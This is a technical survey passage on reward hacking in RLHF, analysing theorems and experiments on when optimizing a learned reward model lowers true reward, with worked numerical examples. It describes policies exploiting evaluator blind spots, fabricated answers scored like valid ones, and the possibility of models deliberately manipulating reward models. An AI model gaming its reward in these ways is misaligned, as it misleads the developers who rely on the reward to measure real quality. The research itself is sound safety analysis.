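Skalse and colleagues proved that ruling out unusual policies, such as a mixture of the best and the worst answer, doesn't avoid such cases. Developers may care only about policies that score well, but Theorem 1 still applies to the policies within any fixed distance of the optimum, because they contain an open set. It applies to nearly deterministic policies for the same reason.

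In the example, a policy that gives A 95% of the time and B 5% has a true value of 1.95 and a learned value of 1.955. A policy that gives A 97.6% of the time and C 2.4% has a value of 1.952 on both. The learned reward still ranks the first policy higher and the true reward ranks the second higher, but their true values differ by only 0.002. Among policies within ε of the best true value, choosing the one with the higher learned value can lower the true value by at most ε.

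The reversal in the table also assumes that true rewards measure how much better one answer is than another. If people can only rank A above B and B above C, there may be no fact about whether a 52% chance of A is better than getting B for certain, in which case the learned reward contains no error.

### Finite sets of policies

Theorem 1 applies only when the policy set contains some policy along with every small enough variation of it. Skalse and colleagues proved a more hopeful result, Theorem 2, for finite sets. They claimed that if a finite set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for every reward function on that set there is another that is non-trivial, not equivalent to it, and unhackable with respect to it.

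The proof gradually changes the reward until it becomes its own negative, which reverses every ranking. A ranking must pass through a tie before it reverses, and the reward at the first tie proves the theorem. Suppose three policies always give A, B and C respectively, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raising B's score causes no disagreement until it reaches 2, where A and B tie. The new reward is then not equivalent to the true one, but it has reversed no ranking. Above 2, it ranks B over A, and the two rewards become a hackable pair.

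*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies a condition missing from the published theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose three policies give A with probability 0, 0.5 and 1, and C otherwise. Their order depends only on whether A scores above, below or the same as C, so every reward keeps the original order, reverses it or makes all three policies equal. None of these is a safe reward that differs in an interesting way. The original proof, in the appendix of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, relied on finding a path from the reward to its negative that avoids trivial rewards, but it undercounted the trivial rewards. When the visit counts lie on a line, trivial rewards separate the reward from its negative, and every path has to cross them. The 2026 paper calls this a minor oversight, which seems fair, since three policies whose visit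 counts don't lie on a line are enough to restore the theorem.

Even in its corrected form, Theorem 2 is of little practical use to a developer. It proves that some safe imperfect reward exists for a finite set of policies, not that the one learned from comparisons is safe. A developer could make the set of policies finite by having a language model give one fixed answer to each prompt and limiting the number of prompts and the length of the answers. This wouldn't help much, because varying the fixed answers across many similar prompts has much the same effect as randomizing on one. With 100 prompts like the one in the table, a model could give A to 52 of them and C to the other 48. Its average true and learned values would both be 1.04. A model that always gives B would have a true value of 1 and a learned value of 1.1, so the learned reward would favor it even though its true value is lower.

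The second premise therefore holds for the policies that matter in RLHF, or comes so close that an exception would be a surprise.

### How little hackability implies

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their main worry is that the definition is symmetric. It counts a policy with high true reward and low learned reward as evidence of hackability, even if no training run would find that policy. For example, a dishwashing robot might in principle solve climate change and get no reward for it, but it is very unlikely to find the solution while learning to wash dishes.

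They do consider some policies of this type dangerous. If simple behavior with high true reward and low learned reward appears early in training, both rewards may improve at first. Developers may then come to trust the learned reward before further optimization lowers the true reward. They suggest weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it, or counting only reversals that lower the true reward by more than some amount ε.

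*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops the second suggestion for errors in a model of the environment, and the same reasoning works for rewards. It counts a reversal only if the two value functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. If r̂ is within B of r* for every answer, the two values of any policy also differ by at most B, and no reversal can exceed B on both sides. In the example with A, B and C, subtracting 0.05 from every learned score doesn't change how policies rank and leaves every error at 0.05 in size, so no reversal can exceed 0.05 on both sides. For a real reward model, though, nobody has a bound that holds for every possible answer, and the errors on strange answers may be very large.

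Despite these limits, Skalse and colleagues conclude in their discussion that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Hackability follows from the theorem, but the claim about safety also needs the premise that optimization finds the reversals and loses true reward by them, which they don't prove. They also acknowledge that, with some care, people had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. From their conclusion they draw a more modest recommendation to use the learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it.

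In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe as "clearly too restrictive" a standard that only a rescaled copy of the true reward can meet. They instead define hackability relative to a base policy, which in RLHF is the model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But a policy that maximizes average speed has the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic fast and leaves drivers stuck on the ramps.

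If a base policy gives A, B and C equally often, the true and learned rewards in the example have a correlation above 0.99. Maximizing the learned reward doubles the true value, from 1 to 2, so the pair is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition but not by Laidlaw and colleagues'. The two definitions agree when maximizing r̂ takes the true reward below the base policy's level, because the new policy then has a higher learned reward but a lower true reward than the base policy, unless the base policy already had the highest possible learned reward.

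Under this definition, not every imperfect reward can be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it and derives a guarantee that a repaired proxy is not hackable relative to its reference policy. The earlier, stricter definition allows no such guarantee unless the repair makes the proxy equivalent to the true reward. The later definition is closer to what people fear from RLHF, which is that the model ends up worse than before. It also makes hackability depend on the effect of full optimization, so a difference between the two rewards is not enough to prove that the proxy is hackable.

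### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues want a conclusion that covers actual harm. Their compression argument, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, defines the true reward as r* = f(z), where z is all the features that matter in an answer, and the evaluator as e = C(z), where C is the compression. Under the hypothesis, three forces produce reward hacking: the compression itself, optimization that pushes the policy into the evaluator's blind spots, and the tendency of policy and evaluator to adapt to each other in ways that preserve them.

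They assume the compression rather than proving it, and their notation doesn't show where the harm comes from. Wahi's objection applies here, since the true reward f(z) is itself a single number. The harm depends on whether C merges answers that f scores differently or reverses their order, and that depends on what the reward model has learned.

Giving good and bad answers the same score doesn't by itself make a policy worse either. Suppose the starting model gives a valid proof 10% of the time, gives a fabricated one 30% of the time, and otherwise admits that it has no proof. The evaluator scores both kinds of proof at 1 and the admission at 0. Under the formula for the optimal policy, answers with equal scores keep their relative frequencies, so very strong optimization leads to 25% valid and 75% fabricated proofs. If the true reward is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for the other two answers,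 the average true reward rises from 0.10 to 0.25. If an honest admission instead has a true reward of 0.5, the average falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The evaluator is the same in both cases, and both pairs of learned and true rewards are hackable.

Wang and colleagues claim that training favors whichever answer is easier to produce. This may well be true, but it is a further claim about how training searches, and the formula for the optimal policy has no term for how hard an answer is to produce. Evidence for the claim therefore has to come from experiments.

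They do cite experiments. They describe the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured as "a structural guarantee when optimizing compressed objectives". But measuring a decline with some reward models doesn't guarantee what will happen with others. Coste and colleagues prevented the decline with an ensemble that still reduced every answer to one number.

Wang and colleagues cite only one mathematical result for inevitability, a theorem about best-of-n and similar methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but under it the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. Khalaf and colleagues list four possibilities, including steady improvement. Best-of-n on the answers A, B and C improves steadily because the answer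 with the higher score is always better.

Even the claim of a single turning point needs a condition the theorem omits. Suppose an answer's true reward is 1 if its learned reward is between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the starting model's answers or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.09 with one sample, 0.70 with 20, 0.06 with 500 and almost 1 with 100,000. The average rises, falls and rises again, even though this true reward satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

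Mutual adaptation is the least settled of the three forces. Wang and colleagues cite a study of repeated RLHF in which retraining the reward model on updated feedback slowed overoptimization, though the gains shrank each round. They also recommend updating the reward model continuously as a remedy. The same process can therefore remove blind spots or preserve them, depending on how developers run it.

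Another of their remedies is to replace single scores with detailed feedback on separate goals or steps. If developers add up the separate scores for training, the total is again one number, and by Theorem 1 it is hackable unless it matches the true reward exactly. Detailed feedback could still make the errors much smaller or move them to answers that the policy rarely gives, but neither Theorem 1 nor the hypothesis measures the size of an error or how often a policy gives the affected answers.

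## When optimization turns disagreement into loss

The construction argument still requires its third premise, that optimizing r̂ leads from the better policy in a wrongly ranked pair to the worse one. Whether it does depends on the sequence of policies that training produces.

### How true reward changes along the way

The formula for the optimal policy describes one such route. Write λ for 1/β, so that λ is zero when the KL penalty is infinitely strong and grows as the penalty weakens. For a single prompt, the optimal policy is

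π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ r̂(y)) / Z(λ)

Here Z(λ) is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(λ r̂(y)) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 the formula gives the starting policy, and raising λ means optimizing harder.

To see what happens to each answer, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to λ. The starting probabilities don't change, and the derivative of log Z(λ) is the policy's average learned reward, E_λ[r̂]. This leaves

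d log π_λ(y) / dλ = r̂(y) − E_λ[r̂]

Answers that score above the current average become more common, and answers below it become rarer. The average true reward is the sum of π_λ(y) · r*(y), so it changes at a rate equal to the sum of π_λ(y) · (r̂(y) − E_λ[r̂]) · r*(y). That sum is the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy:

d E_λ[r*] / dλ = Cov_λ(r*, r̂)

Average true reward therefore rises as long as r̂ and r* are positively correlated across answers sampled from the current policy. Replacing r* with r̂ turns their covariance into the variance of r̂, which is never negative, so the average learned reward never falls.

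The covariance is also a sum over pairs of answers, with each pair counted once:

Cov_λ(r*, r̂) = Σ π_λ(y) · π_λ(y′) · (r*(y) − r*(y′)) · (r̂(y) − r̂(y′))

A pair adds to the sum when the two rewards rank its answers in the same order, and subtracts from it when they rank them in opposite orders. If r̂ ranks every answer to the prompt correctly, no pair subtracts, so true reward never falls however hard developers optimize, even if the differences between the scores are badly wrong. Most such reward models are hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but this kind of optimization doesn't lower true reward when it uses them.

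With many prompts, the result holds for each prompt separately if the policy can adjust its answers to each one independently. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training may lose a success on one prompt while gaining a less valuable success on another, because the reward model overrates the second success.

### One wrong score

Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 4. The starting policy produces A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%.

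| β | Probability of C | Average true reward | Average learned reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1% | 1.49 | 1.53 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 3% | 1.57 | 1.71 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.57 | 1.96 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.96 | 2.92 | −0.94 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.03 | 3.97 | −0.07 |

The reward model is the same in every row. At the start, the two rewards rank A and B in the same order, and that pair contributes 0.245 to the covariance. The pairs that include C subtract only 0.035 because C is rare. As C becomes more common, those pairs carry more weight, and they outweigh the pair A and B once β drops below about 1.36, where the average true reward peaks at 1.59. In the last row the covariance is close to zero again because the policy already gives C almost every time, so the average true reward can't fall much further.

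The calculation uses C's score but not its origin, so the table would be the same whether raters never compared C with anything or saw it often and were fooled by it. A curve that rises and then falls is evidence that optimization has reached an error in the reward model, but it can't show whether missing data or misled raters produced the error.

Some wrong rankings never cause a decline. If C's score were 1.5, the reward model would still wrongly rank C above B, but A would have the highest score, and the average true reward would climb steadily toward 2. From this starting policy, it would do so for any C score below 2. In the limit of very strong optimization, the policy gives only the answer with the highest learned reward, so it ends up worse than it started if that answer's true reward is below the starting policy's average.

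According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which concerns hand-written rewards, most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high for bad behavior, and correcting a few of these rewards may be enough to restore good performance. In RLHF, the distinction between scores that are too high and too low is less clear, because comparisons only determine differences between scores. A reward model that scored A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0 would not overrate any of them, but optimizing it would still move the policy to B and lower true reward from 1.49 to 1.

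### Noise that slows improvement and errors that reverse it

The simplest kind of error is random noise. Gao and colleagues consider a learned reward r̂ = X + Z, where X is the true reward of a randomly drawn answer and Z is an error. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward of answers with a given score is

E[X | r̂] = E[X] + (r̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

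Each extra point of learned reward adds Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of a point of true reward, where X is the true reward and Z is the error. If the two vary equally, the gain is half a point. Similarly, the student with the top mark in one exam tends to do a little worse in the next, because a top mark usually owes something to luck. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. True reward rises more slowly than learned reward but never falls, so this kind of noise can't explain a decline.

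The covariance identity extends this result to independent errors that aren't normally distributed. If X and Z are independent under the starting policy, they remain independent as λ grows, because exp(λ(X + Z)) factors into a term in X and a term in Z. The covariance of X with X + Z is then the variance of X, which is never negative. True reward can fall along this path only when Cov(X, Z) is negative and larger in size than Var(X). This means that, among the answers the policy currently gives, the bad ones are overrated by enough to outweigh their lower quality.

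Such a relation can appear during training even if it was absent at the start. Gao and colleagues use the term extremal Goodhart for cases where the policy moves away from the answers on which the reward model trained, and the connection between score and quality weakens. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length even where extra text no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They expected extremal Goodhart to account for most of the decline in their own measurements.

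### When a decline is certain

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing a proxy must eventually reduce true reward. In their model, people care about several attributes, and the proxy leaves out at least one. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

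Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Moving resources toward revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy keeps rising after that and is highest when diversity and well-being are as low as they can go. If they can fall to 0, revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each, and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start. If they can't fall below 3, revenue and engagement reach 6.4 each, and the total is 18.8, still higher than at the start.

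The theorem therefore depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall. It also requires, roughly, that any large enough change to the world be either impossible or undesirable, for example when each further gain in an attribute brings less and less benefit for its cost. If this second condition holds and the system optimizes the proxy fully, true reward eventually drops below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is a loss relative to the starting point, whereas Wang and Huang's model of neglected qualities showed only a shortfall from the ideal.

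The assumptions fit some features of a chatbot's answers better than others. Detail and brevity compete for space, but an answer can become more accurate without becoming less polite. A reward model also rarely ignores a quality altogether if raters respond to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe ways to avoid the loss. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. People can also update the proxy regularly to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates.

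Optimizing a proxy can also lower true reward even when the proxy omits nothing. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy as a point, based on how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward has a direction in which its average rises fastest. If the directions of the true and learned rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, following the learned one from a point inside the solid raises both at first. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along it, and true reward may then fall.

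For example, suppose a prompt has an excellent, a passable and a useless answer, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and learned rewards of 2, 3 and 0. All three are equally likely at the start, and the directions that raise the two rewards fastest are 49 degrees apart. Following the steepest increase in learned reward first eliminates the useless answer, which both rewards rank last, and average true reward rises from 1 to 1.4. After that, the learned reward can only rise by replacing excellent answers with passable ones, and average true reward falls back to 1.

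Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such declines occur in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. They generated true rewards at random and made each proxy by mixing a true reward with another random reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, we can infer little from this figure about how often declines occur in language models.

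They also derived a rule for when to stop. A developer who knows that the two directions are at most θ apart should stop once the gain in learned reward per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the learned reward's direction vector. Beyond that point, at least one true reward within the angle θ would fall. In the example with the excellent answer, the gain per unit drops from 2.16 to 0.71 when the policy turns, and the threshold is 1.63, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak. In the simulations it prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops training as soon as any true reward that θ allows would fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. It also gives no protection if the developer underestimates θ.

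Whether optimization lowers true reward also depends on the method. In the table with A, B and C, the learned and true rewards are 131 degrees apart, so steepest ascent on the learned reward would lower true reward from the first step. Under the KL penalty, true reward rose at first because C was too rare to have much effect.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a proxy reward can produce severe misalignment even when it only slightly treats a means as an end. This can happen in tasks with many steps. The paper describes an agent that earns a large reward for reaching a goal but then has to wait a long time before it can reach the goal again. Suppose the proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward for every step the agent spends at a useful intermediate stage. If each round trip to the goal takes 100 steps, staying at the intermediate stage earns five times as much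 per step, so the agent never goes on to the goal.

### Whether staying close to the starting policy helps

Developers add the KL penalty to keep the policy near answers where the reward model is fairly accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small KL distance isn't always enough. Whether it is enough depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

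Suppose the starting policy has a 1/t³ chance of getting a learned reward above t, for any t of at least 1. Its average learned reward is then 1.5, and its chance of scoring above 1,000 is one in a billion. A policy that raises this chance to 1% has an average of about 16.5, at a KL distance of only 0.15 from the starting policy. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers has the same average, at a distance of 0.0003. By comparison, raising the average of a normal distribution by 15 standard deviations takes a KL distance of at least 112.5.

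Kwa and colleagues prove that when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, there are always policies with an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL distance from the starting policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes over so small a distance, so the apparent improvement comes from errors in the learned reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the true reward stays near its starting level and need not fall below it. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may well find a different policy that moves further from the start and improves true reward.

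They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normal, and scores for random strings were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that one of the reward models scored very highly. Producing the best string 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL distance of more than 13. This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

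Kwa and colleagues state a theorem that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then true reward grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Their proof assumes the limit it is supposed to establish, but the earlier argument about independent errors can replace it when the true reward and the error both have tails thinner than exponential. Without that condition the theorem can fail. For example, if the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the error is exponential with a mean of 1, average true reward rises by less than 1 as β falls toward 1. For any smaller β, no optimal policy exists because the objective has no maximum.

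Independence matters even more. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. A score above 6 then almost always comes from an answer in that range with a large positive error, which is about a million times more common than an answer whose true reward is above 6. As the required score rises, the expected true reward approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because answers near the top of the range need a slightly smaller error to reach the score. With either limit, stronger selection doesn't bring the unlimited gains that independent errors would allow. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to be light-tailed, so they suspect that errors related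 to quality also explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

Laidlaw and colleagues obtain a guarantee that requires neither light tails nor independence. It uses the correlation ρ between the two rewards under the starting policy, and it replaces KL distance with the chi-squared divergence χ², the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 over the new policy's answers. For a single prompt, their theorem is

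true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

Each gain is the change in a reward from the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. The new policy can only give answers that the starting policy sometimes gives.

The correlation in the table with A, B and C is 0.73. At β = 1 the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.07, and the actual gain is 0.08. At β = 0.5 it allows a loss of up to 0.58, and the actual loss is 0.53. As β falls from 1 to 0.5, the KL distance rises from 0.24 to 1.74, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 1 to 23.5. The chi-squared divergence increases much more when a rare answer becomes common, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer it as a penalty.

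A developer who chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed gain can't do worse than the starting policy, because the starting policy has a guaranteed gain of zero. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this avoids reward hacking without guaranteeing any improvement. The developer also needs a value for ρ, which depends on the true reward, and would have to estimate it from a sample of careful judgments.

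Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve on this bound. They consider every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and choose the policy that does best under the least favorable one. In the same units, the guaranteed gain becomes

true gain ≥ ρ · learned gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − (learned gain)²)

This bound equals the actual change in every row of the table. With three answers, only two possible true rewards have the right average, spread and correlation, and the actual one is the less favorable. Under the other, C would be worth 6.3, and optimizing the learned reward would greatly increase the true reward. The correlation under the starting policy can't distinguish the two cases because C makes up only 1% of the answers. Liu, Sun and Zheng report better worst-case results than the earlier method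 in several simulated environments. Their guarantee still depends on the assumed correlation, and it doesn't cover answers that the starting policy never gives.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their chi-squared penalty in RLHF, with a gold reward model supplying the true scores. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. Both prevented the loss, but the difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs with different random seeds, which was 0.27. Finding the best penalty strength also required true scores, which developers usually don't have.

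When a system acts over many steps, penalizing its individual actions may not be enough. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in the situations a policy reaches. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are the same.

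### Cause of the gap or condition for harm

An error in the reward model does harm when optimization is strong enough, but optimization does not cause the gap between learned and true reward. A developer can prevent the harm by correcting the error or by limiting optimization.

Correcting C's score works better than limiting optimization. If the score stays at 4, even the best choice of β raises average true reward only from 1.49 to 1.59. Stronger optimization with the corrected score would bring it close to 2. Limiting optimization avoids most of the damage here but gives up about four fifths of the possible improvement. Gao and colleagues found a similar limitation in their experiments. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early, and at a given KL distance it made no measurable difference to the gold score, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

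The premise that optimization must turn disagreement into loss is therefore false in general. It holds under additional assumptions, such as that the proxy omits an attribute that competes for resources and can fall very low, or that a bad answer gets the highest score. The second assumption is quite plausible for real reward models, because a language model can produce so many different answers that some terrible one probably outscores every good one, and unlimited optimization would eventually find it. But that is a guess about the errors reward models make, and it doesn't follow from their being proxies. Developers also stop far short of unlimited optimization, so the loss in practice depends on how common overrated answers are and how soon training reaches them.

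## What finite preference data contributes

Answers that the reward model overrates do harm once the policy learns to produce them, so developers need to know how soon that happens with real reward models and whether more comparisons would prevent it. Measuring this with people is expensive because each measurement requires many new judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human raters, and most later measurements use the same design.

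### The gold-model experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labeled 100,000 of these pairs. The team set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then optimized the language model against each proxy, using PPO in some runs and best-of-n in others, and tracked the gold score throughout.

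In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and set the gold score to zero at the start. Two simple formulas fit the curves. In both, α describes the early improvement and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. The first row of the table gives the formulas, and the other rows follow from them by calculus.

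| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Value of d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL distance where the whole gain is gone | 4 times that of the peak | about 7.4 times that of the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The KL distance for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so they think it is probably wrong for small d, although the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. Both formulas imply an unlimited loss if d keeps growing, but no experiment went far enough to check this.

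Best-of-n improves and then declines within a few units of KL distance, while PPO needs a much larger distance for the same effect. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL distance to compare optimization strength across methods. When they plotted the gold score against the learned score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. One sample prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the answer with the highest learned score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above the correct one. This isn't an error within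 the experiment, which treats the gold score as the truth, but it shows that the experiment measures loss against another reward model.

### Model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave better results. With reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small change in β can greatly affect the peak gold score and where it occurs. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL distance is 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a KL distance of about 20.

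This trend doesn't show how much of the decline comes from limited capacity. Every proxy in the comparison trained on the same 90,000 labels, and a larger pretrained model may learn more from each label. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how well a small proxy does with unlimited data.

More data also helped, though the coefficients changed less regularly than they did with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues checked whether these models had trained for too few steps. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. New data therefore improved the proxies more than extra training on the same data. Above the threshold, all of them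 improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Policy size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its learned and gold scores was nearly the same, even though one might expect a stronger policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. The comparison covers only two sizes, however, and Gao and colleagues expected their curves to break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

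The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the learned score at a given KL distance, which widened the gap between the learned and gold scores.

### What the experiment isolates

The gold model defines the true reward and also supplies the labels, without noise, so the decline occurs without any rater error. Limited data, limited proxies and optimization are enough to produce it. This supports the view that training produces the gap, since developers can change two of these three causes.

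The experiment is weaker evidence about what would happen without those limits. The largest dataset had 90,000 training comparisons, and the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. Within that range, the decline became milder with more data and larger proxies but did not disappear, and a trend in β can't establish whether it would disappear beyond that range. The design also doesn't cover the mismatch between labels and human intent, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

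They also caution that the reward models may be too similar to each other, since the proxies and the gold model all came from the GPT-3 family. Imitating a larger model from the same family may be easier for a proxy than imitating people, in which case the curves understate the problem.

### Unlimited data

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the limit that the experiment couldn't reach, in which RLHF has infinitely many comparisons between answers sampled from the starting policy. The paper assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true reward, that the reward model can represent the true reward, that the policy model can represent the optimal policy, and that both training steps find the best solution. Under these conditions, RLHF reaches the policy that maximizes true reward minus the KL penalty.

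With unlimited comparisons, the share of times one answer beats another gives the exact probability that it wins, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts that probability into the difference between the two answers' true rewards. The fitted reward then differs from the true reward only by a harmless constant for each prompt.

Unlimited data isn't enough if the reward model has too little capacity. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have lengths 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 1 and −1, and the reward model can only multiply the length by an adjustable number w. The starting policy gives the short and medium answers 49.5% of the time each and the long one 1% of the time. Nearly all comparisons are then between the short and medium answers, where the longer one is better, and the best fit is w = 0.83. The long answer therefore gets the highest score, so very strong optimization lowers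 the average true reward from 0.485 to −1.

If the comparisons instead draw equally on all three answers, the best fit is w = −0.43, and strong optimization leads to the short answer, whose true reward is 0. Better coverage improves the outcome, but true reward still ends below where it started. A reward model that can also use the square of the length would fit all three true rewards exactly in both cases.

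Shi and colleagues prove that an insufficiently flexible reward model can keep RLHF from reaching the optimum even with infinite data. DPO avoids this problem if the policy is flexible enough, because it fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. They think this matters in practice because developers often use reward models much smaller than the policy. In one well-known OpenAI system, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion. When the policy is the weaker of the two, RLHF has the advantage over DPO.

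How much data a method needs also depends on what it assumes about the reward. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d possible features, of which only k affect the true reward. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward learner that looks for a small set of features can reduce it to roughly k · log(d)/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, and ignoring constant factors, the reward learner's error is about a hundredth of DPO's from the same comparisons.

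### Rare answers and coverage

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict the one about unlimited data. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy, and a low enough average error on the data does guarantee low regret. But however small an error developers accept, under some realistic data distributions a reward model can meet that standard and still lead to a policy with large regret. Adding a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem.

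A single prompt is enough to see how this works. Write D(y) for the chance that answer y appears in the data, and ε for the reward model's average error, ignoring signs. Full optimization picks an answer y′ that scores at least as high under r̂ as the truly best answer y*. The regret is therefore at most the error on y* plus the error on y′. Each error contributes to ε in proportion to how common its answer is, which gives

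regret ≤ ε / D_min

where D_min is the probability of the rarest answer. With an average error of 0.0002, the bound is 0.001 if every answer appears at least 20% of the time. If the rarest answer appears once in 100,000, the bound is 20.

The large bound can describe a real loss. Suppose all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is right about every answer except that rare one, which is worth 0 but scores 20. The average error is 0.0002. If the data come from the starting policy and β is 1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the rare answer's probability by e^20, about 485 million, and every other answer's by at most e, before rescaling. The trained policy then gives the worthless answer more than 99.9% of the time.

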